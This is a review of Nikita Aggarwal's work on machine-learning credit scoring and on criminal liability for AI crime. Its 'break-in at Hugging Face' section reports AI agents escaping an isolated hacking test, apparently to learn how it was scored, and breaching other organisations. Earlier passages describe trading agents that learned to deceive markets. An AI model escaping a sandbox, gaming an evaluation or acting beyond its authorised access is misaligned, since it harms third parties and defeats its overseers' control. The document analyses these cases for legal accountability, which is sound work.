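# Nikita Aggarwal on AI crime and the regulation of machine learning in consumer credit

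## Aggarwal's career and how lenders score borrowers

Nikita Aggarwal is a legal scholar at the University of Miami who works on technology law and consumer finance. She mainly studies how the law should treat lenders that use machine learning and large amounts of personal data to decide who gets a loan and at what price. She also co-wrote an early review of AI crime, meaning crimes in which artificial intelligence plays an essential part, either as a person's tool or by acting on its own.

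She came to both subjects from legal practice. According to the University of Miami, she studied law at the London School of Economics, then worked as a lawyer, first at Clifford Chance in London and later at the International Monetary Fund in Washington. In both jobs she dealt with sovereign debt restructuring, the renegotiation of debts that governments cannot pay. A conference biography, *Nikita Aggarwal*, also lists reform of financial law in the euro area among her work in the IMF's legal department. She turned from government debt to household borrowers at Oxford, where she wrote a doctorate in law and joined the Digital Ethics Lab, a research group at the Oxford Internet Institute. She then held a fellowship at the Carr Center for Human Rights Policy at Harvard, followed by a post at the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles.

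From there she moved to Miami. She was an associate professor there in November 2025, the date of the University of Miami's *Advancing scholarship and forging connections through the Law & Finance Workshop* (2025), an account of a monthly online seminar that she founded in 2024. In it she remarks that fast technological change can make legal scholarship obsolete sooner. That is a fair warning about her own field, where the technology has changed a good deal since she began to publish. Her main works, in order, are these:

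- In *Algorithmic Credit Scoring and the Regulation of Consumer Credit Markets* (2018), an essay for the Oxford law faculty's blog, she asks whether the UK's existing rules can cope with lenders that use machine learning.
- In *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (2019), she and three colleagues at the Digital Ethics Lab ask which crimes AI makes possible and who could answer for them.
- In *The Norms of Algorithmic Credit Scoring* (2021), an article in the Cambridge Law Journal, she asks how regulators should weigh efficiency, fairness and privacy against one another.
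- In *When All Data Is Credit Data* (2023), her doctoral thesis, she asks whether the new methods can reduce poverty and inequality, as their promoters suggest.
- In *Locating Consumer Financial Regulation* (2025), an article in the Cardozo Law Review, she asks whether regulators should control the flow of personal data or the uses that firms make of it.

She and Carl Öhman have also written about what would happen to users and their data if Facebook failed. She contributed a chapter, *Financial Market Regulation* (2025), to an encyclopedia of AI and law. Her work has appeared or will appear in publications including the Harvard Journal of Law and Technology, according to the University of Miami's *Associate law professor publishes article on consumer financial regulation* (2025).

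### From the loan officer to the credit score

For most of the twentieth century, a person who wanted a bank loan went to a branch and talked to a loan officer. The officer collected what economists call hard information, such as income and employment, and a good deal of soft information. Aggarwal writes in her thesis that soft information could include how applicants dressed, what the neighbours thought of their families and whether they went to church on Sunday. Lenders treated these details as signs of character, which they used to judge who would repay.

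Interviews were expensive, especially for small loans, so lenders mostly dealt with people nearby whom they often already knew. Interviews also left loan officers' prejudices unchecked. Some of the bias arose without hostility, because most officers were white men, who could learn about applicants like themselves more easily than about anyone else.

Statistical credit scoring replaced much of that judgement with a formula. Researchers in the United States first applied the idea to borrowers around 1940, using linear discriminant analysis. An analyst uses records of past loans to find a weight for each fact about a borrower, so that the weighted sum best separates people who repaid from those who did not. Applying the same weights to a new applicant's facts gives that applicant's score. British lenders began importing American systems in the 1980s, when they were under pressure to cut costs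 and blamed manual assessment for a rise in bad loans.

The formulas used few facts. Age, income, marital status and address came from the application form. Bankruptcies, court judgments and entries on the electoral roll came from credit reference agencies, which pool lenders' records about borrowers. The three main agencies in the UK are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Repayment history usually carried the most weight. Experian's UK score runs from 0 to 999, and a "good" score lies between 881 and 960. Many lenders sort applicants into bands by score, set an interest rate for each band and refuse anyone below a cut-off.

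Cheap scoring made it practical for lenders to offer small, unsecured loans to people they had never met. UK household debt rose from about 75 per cent of disposable income in 1987 to over 150 per cent in 2008. Aggarwal attributes this rise to looser credit rules as well as scoring. Governments had relaxed the rules partly so that borrowing could make up for stagnant wages and limited welfare.

### Borrowers without a record

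When an applicant has hardly any repayment history, a formula that relies on it has little data to use. The industry calls people with little credit history thin-file borrowers and people with none no-file borrowers, and it also calls both groups credit invisible. A lender may assign them the average default rate, adjusted for something like age or postcode, or treat the missing record as a bad sign. Either way, they tend to get a refusal or an expensive offer, and some end up borrowing from payday lenders.

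In the 2021 article, Aggarwal puts the credit invisible at nearly 10 per cent of the UK population. In the thesis, Aggarwal relies on two Experian estimates: 5.8 million adults in 2018, or roughly 9 per cent of the population, and about 5 million in 2022, or 7 per cent. These percentages appear to be shares of the whole population, including children. As a share of adults, the 2018 figure would be nearer 11 per cent.

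Experian attributed the fall to the use of new kinds of data in credit files. That may well be right, but Experian sells such data. The figure also measures credit files rather than loans, so a person can drop out of it without being approved for a loan.

Borrowers have thin credit files for different reasons. Some have chosen not to borrow, or rent their homes and pay by debit card, which traditionally left no trace in a credit file. Others are young, have recently arrived in the country, or have faced discrimination from lenders. Some have too little income to repay a loan. Sheffield Central and two Edinburgh constituencies have some of the highest rates of credit invisibility, which Experian attributes mainly to their large student populations. Both safe and risky borrowers can therefore have thin files, and a lender that treats them all as risky will turn away people who would have repaid.

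### Alternative data and machine learning

Lenders use algorithmic credit scoring, which the thesis calls "alternative credit scoring", to try to tell these borrowers apart. It combines machine learning with alternative data, information that lenders have not traditionally used. Some of this data, such as a record of rent or phone bills paid on time, is close to ordinary credit data because it shows someone meeting a regular obligation. Other kinds are much less similar. Wonga, a British online payday lender, described in a patent a system that could check applicants' social media and browsing history. Aggarwal treats Wonga, which collapsed in 2018, as a cautionary example. Doug Merrill, who ran the American scoring company Zest AI, spoke in 2012 of feeding thousands of data points into a score even though many were missing or wrong. Aggarwal took the title of her thesis from his view that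 all data is credit data.

A traditional scorecard gives each fact about an applicant a fixed number of points, whatever else is true of them. A machine-learning model can capture how facts combine. For example, a recent change of address might mean little for a student but more for someone who has also just missed a phone bill. Aggarwal points out in the 2018 essay that such models can also handle raw, unstructured data with very many variables, and that lenders can update them as the population changes. She thought deep learning, which passes data through many layers of simple calculations, was especially promising for this kind of data.

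To build a model, a lender starts with a training set of past loans. Each entry records what the lender knew when the borrower applied and what happened afterwards, typically whether the borrower defaulted within a fixed period. The training procedure adjusts the model until its predictions fit those outcomes, and the lender then tests the model on loans held back from training. For a new applicant, the model estimates the probability of default. Multiplying that probability by the share of the loan the lender would lose in a default gives the expected loss on each pound lent.

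The lender still has to choose a cut-off, and any cut-off produces two kinds of mistake. If "will repay" is the positive prediction, a false positive is a borrower who gets the loan and defaults, and a false negative is an applicant who is refused but would have repaid. (Analysts who treat default as the positive prediction swap the two labels.) A stricter cut-off reduces false positives but increases false negatives. To reduce both, the lender needs better predictions, which promoters of alternative data offer.

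A lender can identify its false positives when borrowers default, but it can't identify its false negatives, because people who get no loan have no chance to repay one. The training data therefore comes mostly from the kinds of people whom earlier methods accepted, and there is least data on the borrowers whom the new methods are meant to help. In the essay, Aggarwal raises the related worry that a model trained on a mostly white population could be biased against other applicants. She adds that chance correlations in the training data can produce wrong predictions about new people.

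### Who knows more, the lender or the borrower?

Borrowers usually know things about their own risk that a lender cannot see, such as whether their job is secure or how much they owe to relatives. Suppose, for example, that a lender earns £100 on a £1,000 loan if the borrower repays and loses £600 if the borrower defaults. It breaks even when the chance of default is one in seven, or about 14 per cent. Suppose also that half of its thin-file applicants have a 5 per cent chance of default and the other half have a 35 per cent chance. If the lender cannot tell them apart, the average risk is 20 per cent and it expects to lose £40 a loan, so it refuses them all.

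The lender could raise its charge to £150, which would cover the average risk. But the safe applicants know they are safe, and many will find £150 too high and not borrow. If only the risky half remain, the lender must charge about £323 to break even. Economists call this adverse selection. With data that separated the two groups, the lender could go back to charging the safe applicants £100 and expect to make £65 on each of their loans. The risky applicants would gain nothing, since the lender would either charge them £323 or refuse them.

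Credit reference agencies exist partly to narrow this gap. In *Big Data and the Obsolescence of Consumer Credit Reports*, another post for the Oxford blog, Aggarwal explains that shared records reduce both adverse selection and moral hazard, the temptation for borrowers to be less careful once they have the money. Algorithmic credit scoring could narrow the gap further, and she claims it could even give lenders the advantage. In the 2018 essay, she describes a lender that uses behavioural data to find people when they are extremely vulnerable and sends them a bad offer, which they accept without reading the terms or shopping around. Apps that help people manage their money might protect them, but she doubts this would be enough, because the people who most need such apps are the least likely to use them, and because app developers would struggle to match lenders' records of many borrowers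 over many years.

"Reversal" is a little too strong a word for this, because a borrower who plans to leave her job next month still has information that no model has. The lender gains knowledge of how thousands of similar people behaved after they borrowed, which a first-time borrower lacks. The essay presents the exploitation as a risk and gives no cases of it.

### The two UK regimes

Two bodies of UK law apply to credit scoring, each with its own regulator. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises lenders and requires them to assess a borrower's creditworthiness. This covers both the risk that the lender won't be repaid and affordability, meaning whether the borrower can repay without serious harm to their finances. The two often go together, but someone who pays every instalment on time by skipping meals is a good risk for the lender even though the loan is unaffordable. A model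 trained only to predict defaults would classify that loan as a success.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, which applies to lenders and almost any other organisation that handles personal data. The core of that law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU regulation that the UK kept a version of after Brexit. Two of its principles matter most for credit. Purpose limitation requires a firm to collect data for a stated purpose and not reuse it in ways incompatible with that purpose. Data minimisation allows the firm to use only the data it needs. People also have the right to see the data firms hold about them and to receive meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. In her post on credit reports, Aggarwal argues that these rights should oblige credit reference agencies to show consumers far more than they do, including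 the main kinds of alternative data that lenders use and how much weight they give each.

Aggarwal's proposals in 2018 were moderate. She thought that the FCA's broad principles, such as the duty to treat customers fairly, were flexible enough to cover the new methods. She wanted lenders to check the quality of their data and to keep testing and auditing their models. She also suggested that regulators use machine learning themselves, for instance to judge whether an advertisement is misleading by measuring how consumers respond to it.

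She was more cautious about data protection. She saw it as an important safeguard, but algorithmic credit scoring largely depends on reusing data collected for other purposes, and a strict reading of purpose limitation could rule out much of what might help thin-file borrowers. A demanding right to an explanation could also push lenders towards simpler, less accurate models. She concluded that the law needed careful calibration but did not say where to draw the line.

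## AI crime: the threats and who can be held liable

Aggarwal wrote about AI crime with Thomas King (the first author), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi at the Digital Ethics Lab, so the views in their article are not hers alone. *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (King, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) reviews academic work on crimes that AI makes possible, and many of the arguments belong to the scholars it cites. The article came out online in February 2019 and in print in 2020.

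They count something as an AI crime if it is an offence under English criminal law and probably would not have happened without AI. They call AI "essential" to such a crime, which is weaker than "necessary", in the way that transport is essential for a trip between Paris and Rome even though a determined traveller could walk. They define AI by its behaviour, so a machine counts if it acts in ways that we would call intelligent in a person, whether or not it thinks. On that definition a machine can easily carry out a criminal act, but it is much less clear that it can have a guilty mind.

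Two experiments persuaded Aggarwal and her co-authors that the threat was real. In the first, Seymour and Tully used machine learning to write phishing messages, which trick people into giving away personal details, and tailored each one to a social media user's past behaviour and public profile. Users clicked on the links. In the second, Martínez-Miranda and two colleagues simulated a market in which a trading agent, trained by trial and error, repeatedly placed false orders because they were profitable. The first experiment stopped short of fraud and the second was a simulation, so they are evidence of what AI could do in 2016 but not of how often criminals would use it.

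### How the review found its crimes

In October 2017 the team searched Google Scholar, PhilPapers, Scopus, SSRN and Web of Science. A general search for AI and crime mostly returned papers about using AI to catch criminals. They then searched separately for each crime area in *Archbold*, the main reference book for criminal lawyers in the UK. They kept acts that were crimes under domestic law, were plausible with existing technology and needed AI.

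Five areas produced results: financial and commercial crime, drugs, offences against the person, sexual offences, and theft and fraud. Nine produced nothing significant: conspiracy, money laundering, driving offences, criminal damage, firearms, crimes against the state, and offences against public order, justice and morals.

The nine areas where the review found nothing reflect what academics were studying in 2017 more than what criminals were doing. The team read only the first 50 Google Scholar results for each area, and the other four databases returned 40 results in total for the five successful areas, half of them from a single search on drugs. Each of these searches also required the word "ethics", which probably excluded much technical work. King and colleagues warn that a concern missing from the literature may still be a real one. Hacking, for example, does not appear in any of the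 fourteen headings, and the review mostly leaves AI in cybersecurity to future research.

### Four threats in five areas of crime

The review describes four general threats:

- Emergence: an artificial agent may behave in more sophisticated ways than its design suggests, for example when trading agents start to collude without anyone having planned it.
- Liability: the law may find nobody who both committed the act and had the required state of mind.
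- Monitoring: investigators may struggle to trace an act to a person, to keep up with the speed and number of agents, or to spot a scheme spread over several systems.
- Psychology: AI may win a victim's trust, or make a user more willing to commit a crime.

Financial crime raises the most of them.

| Crime area | Examples in the review | General threats |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce, financial markets and insolvency | Trading agents that manipulate prices; pricing software that colludes | Emergence, liability, monitoring |
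| Harmful or dangerous drugs | Unmanned submarines that smuggle drugs; bots that advertise them | Monitoring, psychology |
| Offences against the person | Harassment with bots or fake videos; automated interrogation that becomes torture | Liability, psychology |
| Sexual offences | Robots or chatbots that simulate abuse | Psychology |
| Theft, fraud, forgery and personation | Tailored phishing; cloned profiles and voices | Monitoring |

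The evidence for the rows in the table is very uneven. For fraud, the review cites field experiments. In one, LinkedIn users accepted 56 per cent of friendship requests from cloned profiles, and in another, personalised phishing worked four times as well as generic phishing. For drugs, it cites submarines seized by American police, but these were remote-controlled, so they still had human operators. The review leaves open whether sex robots are linked to real offences.

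Collusion is the clearest case of emergence. Suppose two shops each use software that instantly matches the other's price cuts. A cut then wins no extra customers and lowers both shops' income, so a program that learns from experience may stop cutting. Prices stay high even though nobody at either shop has spoken to the other, but competition law normally requires an agreement.

Blauth, Gstrein and Zwitter (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Crime: An Overview of Malicious Use and Abuse of AI*, instead distinguish using AI to do harm from abusing weaknesses in AI systems. The first group includes social engineering, misinformation, hacking and autonomous weapons. The second includes attacks that corrupt a model, attacks that reveal whose data trained it, algorithmic trading, and unintended outcomes. This scheme covers hacking properly and recognises that AI systems can themselves be targets.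 But unintended outcomes fit awkwardly under "abuse", since there may be no abuser, and classifying a harm does not establish who is criminally liable for it. The older review is more useful for deciding liability because it starts from criminal offences.

### The guilty act and the guilty mind

A crime usually has two parts. The *actus reus* is the guilty act, which the defendant must have done voluntarily. The *mens rea* is the guilty mind. Some crimes require intention, while for others knowledge, recklessness or negligence is enough. A diner who takes someone else's coat home by mistake has committed the *actus reus* of theft without the *mens rea*.

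AI can separate a criminal act from the intent to commit it. A person may intend a crime that a machine then carries out, or a machine may do something that no person intended or foresaw. Williams, a legal scholar whom King and colleagues quote, points out that the less a firm knows about its own system, the more easily it can deny liability, so the law may give firms an incentive not to examine their systems.

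### A trading agent that nobody told to deceive

Suppose a firm buys a trading agent from a developer and gives it the goal of making a profit. The agent learns that it can move prices by placing and withdrawing orders, and other traders lose money. Nobody at either company asked for this or noticed it. The review's definition of market manipulation requires an intention to deceive.

The review takes four models of liability from the legal scholar Hallevy. The most radical is direct liability, which would make the agent the defendant. A prosecutor would have to show that the agent acted voluntarily and meant to deceive. Hallevy argues that an AI system's analysis parallels human understanding, and a court could in principle attribute a state of mind to software much as it attributes employees' intentions to a company. But a trading agent, unlike a company, is not a legal person. The agent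 also can't contest the charge, and the legal philosopher Hildebrandt argues that punishment without that possibility is only discipline. Worse, a conviction might let the people behind the agent escape liability.

Perpetration by another treats the agent as a tool, so the prosecutor must prove that a person intended the crime. This would work if a trader had chosen the agent because it deceived other traders, but no one did so here. The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggests making agents refuse criminal orders unless the person deploying them explicitly overrides the refusal, which would leave clear evidence of intent. That would help with criminals who give orders, but no one ordered a crime in this case.

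Command responsibility, which comes from military law, holds officers liable for crimes by their forces if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them. A head of trading who ignored warnings about the agent looks a little like such an officer. The review says this model uses knowledge as its standard, but "should have known" is closer to negligence. The model also assumes a clear chain of command, which may not exist between a trading firm and an outside software supplier.

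The natural-probable-consequence model suits the case best. The prosecutor must prove that the deception was a natural and probable result of what the developer or user did, and that they were reckless or negligent, but not that anyone intended or knew about it. After Martínez-Miranda's experiment, a developer could hardly call such behaviour unimaginable, but it is harder to prove that it was probable for this agent in this market. A court would also have to decide how much testing counts as reasonable, and whether the fault lay in the original code or in what the agent learned later. If the offence requires an intention to deceive, proof of negligence isn't enough to convict anyone.

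The same difficulty arises when prosecuting the firm rather than a person. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* considers a similar American example, a small securities firm whose AI agent trades when its human traders are away. A US company can be criminally liable for what its employees do at work, but generally only if an employee had wrongful intent.

### Should the law drop the guilty mind?

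Strict liability would solve this problem by removing the need to prove fault. The firm that deployed the trading agent would be liable simply because the agent manipulated the market. Firms would no longer benefit from ignorance, and they would have a reason to test their agents thoroughly because they would be liable for whatever they missed. Floridi has proposed a version for cases where many people's actions are harmless individually but combine to produce a crime. Everyone who made a difference to the outcome would share the liability.

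Williams objects that criminal law is entitled to condemn people only because it normally convicts those who meant or knew what they were doing. On this view, difficulty in proving a guilty mind is no reason to stop requiring one. McAllister, who writes about automated interrogation, adds that a compromise in which the law requires less fault but imposes a lighter sentence could produce a sentence that is both too light for the victim's injury and too heavy for what the defendant did.

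Williams's objection is strongest against imprisonment and weakest against compensation, which civil law often awards without proof of intent. A fine on a company falls between the two. The trading firm could therefore repay the other traders, and perhaps lose its licence, without a criminal conviction.

### Preventing the crime instead

The review also covers ways to prevent AI crimes. One is to build legal rules into the agent, so that software checks each plan and blocks unlawful ones. Hildebrandt objects that people can challenge in court how a law applies to them, but they can't argue with a program that has already made the forbidden act impossible. A more practical problem arises with the trading agent. Honest traders also withdraw orders, and they differ from dishonest ones in their intention, which a filter can't observe.

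Regulators could instead require developers to test new trading agents in a simulated market before releasing them. Real markets are chaotic, so a simulation cannot reliably predict what a particular agent will do on a particular day. It can still show that some kind of misconduct is possible, which is how Martínez-Miranda found the deceptive orders. Of the four remedies, this seems the most useful for a firm that wants to obey the law, though a dishonest firm could skip the test.

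Manufacturers could help investigators trace AI tools used in crimes by leaving identifying marks in hardware or software, as Adobe did by watermarking the audio from its voice-copying program. But no authority controls everyone who can build such tools, and a criminal can use one that leaves no watermark.

The last proposal, from van Lier, is to link the monitoring of separate systems. A social network would notify a stock exchange about suspicious promotion of a share, and the exchange would check for matching trades and report back so that the network could act. The review doesn't raise an objection to this, but it mentions elsewhere that connecting several orders in one market to a single legal entity can take considerable effort. Connecting them to an anonymous account on another company's website is harder still. Such a system would also require firms to share a lot of information about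 people who have done nothing wrong.

The authors found no proposed remedies for psychological manipulation of victims. The solutions in the literature dealt only with humanlike machines that might encourage their users to offend.

### Chatbots that persuade

That gap mattered less in 2019, because chatbots were poor at conversation. King and colleagues saw reason to doubt that machines could manipulate individuals over a long period. They expected criminals to use bots to find susceptible people and then have a human take over the conversation.

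This part of the review is now out of date. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more relevant because fraud also depends on getting people to part with money. Persuading someone to give to a real cause is easier than keeping up a false identity for months, so the study doesn't settle how well AI would do at long confidence tricks. But the review's main reason for doubt was that machines could not hold a convincing conversation, which is no longer true.

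### The gap in liability

Its concerns about liability have lasted better. The Law Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, a 2025 discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, discusses much the same problem. One of its examples, described in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*, is a company that lets an AI system write to investors without a human checking each message. If the system makes false statements, no employee knows about them. Recklessness might be easier to prove than knowledge, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the company was aware of the risk.

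According to Legal Cheek, a legal news site, the Law Commission warns in its paper of "liability gaps", in which no person or company is liable for what an AI system does. The Commission also discusses giving AI systems legal personality, which would remove one obstacle to holding them directly liable. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the Commission saw a need for some way to sanction a system that committed an offence. The Commission made no proposals for reform.

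### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The broadcaster KQED explains that OpenAI had told the models to hack but hadn't told them to leave the test or attack another company. The evaluation group METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

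The case also supports the review's point that crimes can be hard to trace to their source. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous system had attacked it but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI identified its own models as responsible about a week later. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, note that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during similar tests.

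A person who knowingly did the same thing would have committed a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out. OpenAI apparently did not intend this attack by AI agents, so liability for perpetration by another does not apply. Liability for a natural probable consequence seems more likely to apply, since a company that tells capable models to hack should expect some risk that they will hack the wrong target. But Mills (2026) says in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that the Act requires proof of human intent, so negligence would not be enough.

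No criminal charges appear to have followed the attack. Mills reported none as of 13 October 2026, although the FBI had known about the attack before OpenAI noticed it, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The cases that have reached court are civil.

A legal nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in September under California's computer crime law. The suit relies on a state law, in force since January, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly", which may be difficult to prove despite the January law. OpenAI knew that it was running models with instructions to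 hack, but by its own account, it learned that they had attacked Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided much of this difficulty when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of misleading people about its testing. The state wants a court order to stop the harm, the surrender of profits, and fines of $2,500 per violation. It argues that the attack was foreseeable and the safeguards inadequate. This argument is close to the natural-probable-consequence model, but without the criminal conviction.

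Foreseeability will probably depend on what had already happened. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Only incidents before July can show that OpenAI should have expected the attack, but the complaint lists several, including one at the Wikimedia Foundation. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair objection to being the one sued, but it is a weak answer on foreseeability, because a risk the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee.

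Mills reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the federal hacking law to "AI agent operators". Whether the bill would meet Williams's objection depends on what an operator would have to know or ignore for a court to convict them.

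## Efficiency, fairness and privacy: what data lenders should be allowed to use

In 2018, Aggarwal left open how strictly the law should limit lenders' use of personal data. In *The Norms of Algorithmic Credit Scoring* (2021), she argued for strict limits. Her argument has five steps:

1. UK law on consumer credit and data protection already serves three goals: allocative efficiency, distributional fairness and privacy as autonomy.
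2. Efficiency and fairness often align in this market, because more accurate scoring can help people with thin files.
3. Both can conflict with privacy, because the extra accuracy comes from extra personal data.
4. Borrowers can't resolve that conflict for themselves by giving or refusing consent.
5. The duties that data protection law places on lenders haven't resolved it either.

Aggarwal calls the result a "data protection gap" and wants regulators to close it, even though some borrowers with little credit history would lose access to loans in the short term.

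### Three goals taken from existing law

Aggarwal takes her three goals from existing law. She reasons that the UK's credit and data protection rules are mature and have well-stated aims, so regulators mainly need to rebalance those aims. She accepts that a newer field, such as automated moderation of social media, might need a different method.

Allocative efficiency means that credit goes to borrowers who are able and willing to repay it, with little waste. Lenders' duties to assess credit risk and affordability both serve this goal. The affordability duty also serves distributional fairness, because unaffordable debt does the most harm to people with little spare income. Aggarwal's idea of fairness draws on the philosopher John Rawls, and she is most concerned about unequal outcomes that result from unequal opportunities.

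Privacy as autonomy, an idea from data protection law, is control over how others use data about oneself, including data that is already public. It covers much more than a bank's duty of secrecy, which stops the bank from revealing private facts about a customer. Suppose a running club posts a member's race times online. A lender that reads them learns no secret, but if it treats a slow season as a sign that she may fall ill and miss payments, she has lost some control over how others see her. Aggarwal values this control because it lets people shape their own identities.

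Since all three goals are already in the law, a regulator can't easily dismiss any of them. But taking the goals from the law doesn't show how much weight each should have. Data protection law itself aims both to protect people's rights and to let data move freely across borders. When Aggarwal concludes that privacy should take priority, she relies on a further judgement about how bad it would be to live in a "surveillance society".

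### What more data can and cannot do

The case for alternative data is that it makes lending decisions more accurate. A model with recent information can weigh an old default against months of prompt payments, or account for irregular income from gig work. When it uses many data points, a single error, such as a credit record that lists a living person as dead, is less likely to decide the outcome. Lenders could also adjust fees during the loan as the borrower's behaviour changes. Aggarwal expects the largest gains for thin-file borrowers, who have little credit history, which is why she thinks efficiency and fairness often align. She cites American mortgage studies but notes that they may not apply to the UK.

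Aggarwal also cautions that lenders trained many of these models in the fairly mild economic conditions that followed the 2008 financial crisis, so the models may predict badly in a recession. In her thesis, she adds that online lenders were more willing to lend to risky borrowers when interest rates were low and regulation was light, and became stricter as conditions worsened. This suggests that borrowers who gain access to credit in good times may lose it in a downturn, though it doesn't show that the lenders' models were inaccurate.

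Lenders could also use accurate predictions to pick out the safest applicants with little credit history and ignore the rest. Exploiting vulnerable borrowers, which she warned about in 2018, would be inefficient as well as unfair, because it moves money from borrowers to lenders without producing anything of value.

Borrowers can manipulate the data too. Aggarwal gives the example of someone who registers a fitter relative's exercise tracker in their own name. Bank transactions are harder to fake. Some of the most intrusive data may therefore also be the least reliable once people know lenders use it.

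### Why consent and explanations fall short

Data protection law gives borrowers several ways to protect themselves, but Aggarwal thinks these work badly in consumer credit. People rarely read privacy terms, and they tend to discount harms that are uncertain or far in the future. Even a careful reader could not foresee everything a lender might infer. For example, mouse movements can reveal a person's risk of Alzheimer's disease, and a lender could combine location data with weather records to predict illness.

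Consent also doesn't protect third parties. A borrower who shares her Facebook account reveals information about the friends in her photographs, who haven't applied for a loan or agreed to anything. Economists call this effect on other people an externality.

In the thesis, Aggarwal adds some legal obstacles. Lenders often don't need consent, because they can rely on other grounds such as their "legitimate interests". Deleting a borrower's data doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. An applicant may learn from an explanation why a lender refused her, but the explanation doesn't entitle her to a different decision.

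These arguments are stronger against consent than against explanations. An applicant who learns that a lender has confused her with someone else can correct the mistake, even if she doesn't understand the model. But the explanation comes after the lender has used her data, so it does little to protect her privacy.

The people most likely to use software that blocks tracking are already better off, which is also the weakness of the money-management apps she doubted in 2018.

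### The duties that lenders already have

Lenders must also protect privacy without waiting for borrowers to act. Before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, they must carry out a data protection impact assessment, which describes the risks and how the lender will reduce them. If a high risk remains, they must consult the ICO. They must also build privacy safeguards into their systems.

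Aggarwal argues in the 2021 article that these duties leave lenders too much discretion. Lenders don't publish their assessments, and neither regulator had issued specific guidance on how to assess credit scoring. The ICO had acted against Experian's trade in personal data, but Aggarwal found no action against a lender over algorithmic credit scoring.

Aggarwal suspects that lenders treat the assessments as a box-ticking exercise, partly because algorithmic credit scoring has kept growing. That growth is weak evidence, since it could also have happened if lenders had assessed the risks honestly and found them acceptable. Her thesis has stronger evidence in the fact that, by December 2021, organisations across all sectors had consulted the ICO about high-risk processing only 17 times.

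She first proposes that the FCA and the ICO issue joint guidance making impact assessments mandatory for algorithmic credit scoring. She also wants the FCA to help enforce data protection law, because it knows lenders better and can impose larger fines. By her figures, the FCA can fine a firm up to 20 per cent of its revenue, while the ICO's usual limit is 4 per cent. She argues that this work already falls within the FCA's mandate because "data protection is consumer protection". She would keep the ICO involved because a regulator that works closely with lenders may become too sympathetic to them.

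### How much accuracy would justify using the data?

Aggarwal also wants lenders to prove that personal data makes a "sufficiently significant" improvement to the accuracy of their creditworthiness assessments. They would have to show this before using the data and keep showing it afterwards, including for models they buy from other companies.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a lender assesses 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 have thin files. Adding social media data reduces its mistakes, counting false positives and false negatives together, from 120 to 100:

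| Applicants | Mistakes without social media data | Mistakes with social media data | Fall in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with thin files | 50 (25%) | 34 (17%) | 8 percentage points |
| 800 others | 70 (8.75%) | 66 (8.25%) | 0.5 percentage points |
| All 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 100 (10%) | 2 percentage points |

The lender could say it had cut its mistakes by a sixth. A critic could reply that it had examined 1,000 people's social media to make 20 fewer mistakes. Aggarwal sets no threshold, so her test doesn't settle who is right. She also doesn't say whether both kinds of mistake should count equally. If all 20 are avoided defaults, no additional applicant gets a loan.

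A threshold could also protect some applicants' privacy less than others'. If the FCA required an improvement of at least 2 percentage points for each group, the lender could use the social media data of thin-file applicants but not of anyone else. Aggarwal recognises that her test would protect thin-file borrowers' privacy least, and she objects to a system that protects the rich better than the poor. Applying the threshold to all 1,000 applicants together would treat them equally, but would let the lender examine 800 people's social media for almost no benefit.

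The test is also hard to apply before a lender processes any data. To show that social media data improves its predictions, the lender has to collect some and train a model on it. Regulators could limit the intrusion by requiring a small trial with volunteers, although volunteers may differ from other borrowers.

### Should some data be off limits?

Because of these weaknesses, Aggarwal proposes that the FCA ban the use of social media, fitness and relationship data in credit scoring. She argues that such data reveals intimate parts of people's identities, and that using it subjects friendship, exercise and dating to commercial logic. She would also require techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to data or results so that they reveal little about any one person.

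She raises several objections to her own proposal. Fixed rules are easier to evade and slower to adapt than general principles, and a ban would sacrifice some gains in accuracy. It is also hard to know which data to ban, since a lender can draw intimate conclusions from apparently harmless sources. Removing names would not stop a lender from judging people by the groups they belong to. She still prefers a ban because lenders would process less data and could make fewer intimate inferences.

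Her thesis contains a more serious objection. Aggarwal warns that lenders who can't see negative information about individuals may restrict credit for whole groups they consider risky, such as people on low incomes, much as some already do with thin-file borrowers.

In 2019, Google stopped lending apps on Android phones in India from collecting borrowers' contacts and call logs. UCLA Anderson Review's *Privacy Comes at a Cost for Fintech Borrowers* describes a 2026 study of the change by Shohini Kundu and six colleagues. They used more than 200,000 applications to one large lender to compare Android users with iPhone users, whom the change did not affect. Applications from Android users rose by about 26 per cent, which suggests that people valued the extra privacy. But the approval rate fell by 16 to 18 percentage points, and younger, poorer and first-time borrowers were the most likely to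 lose out.

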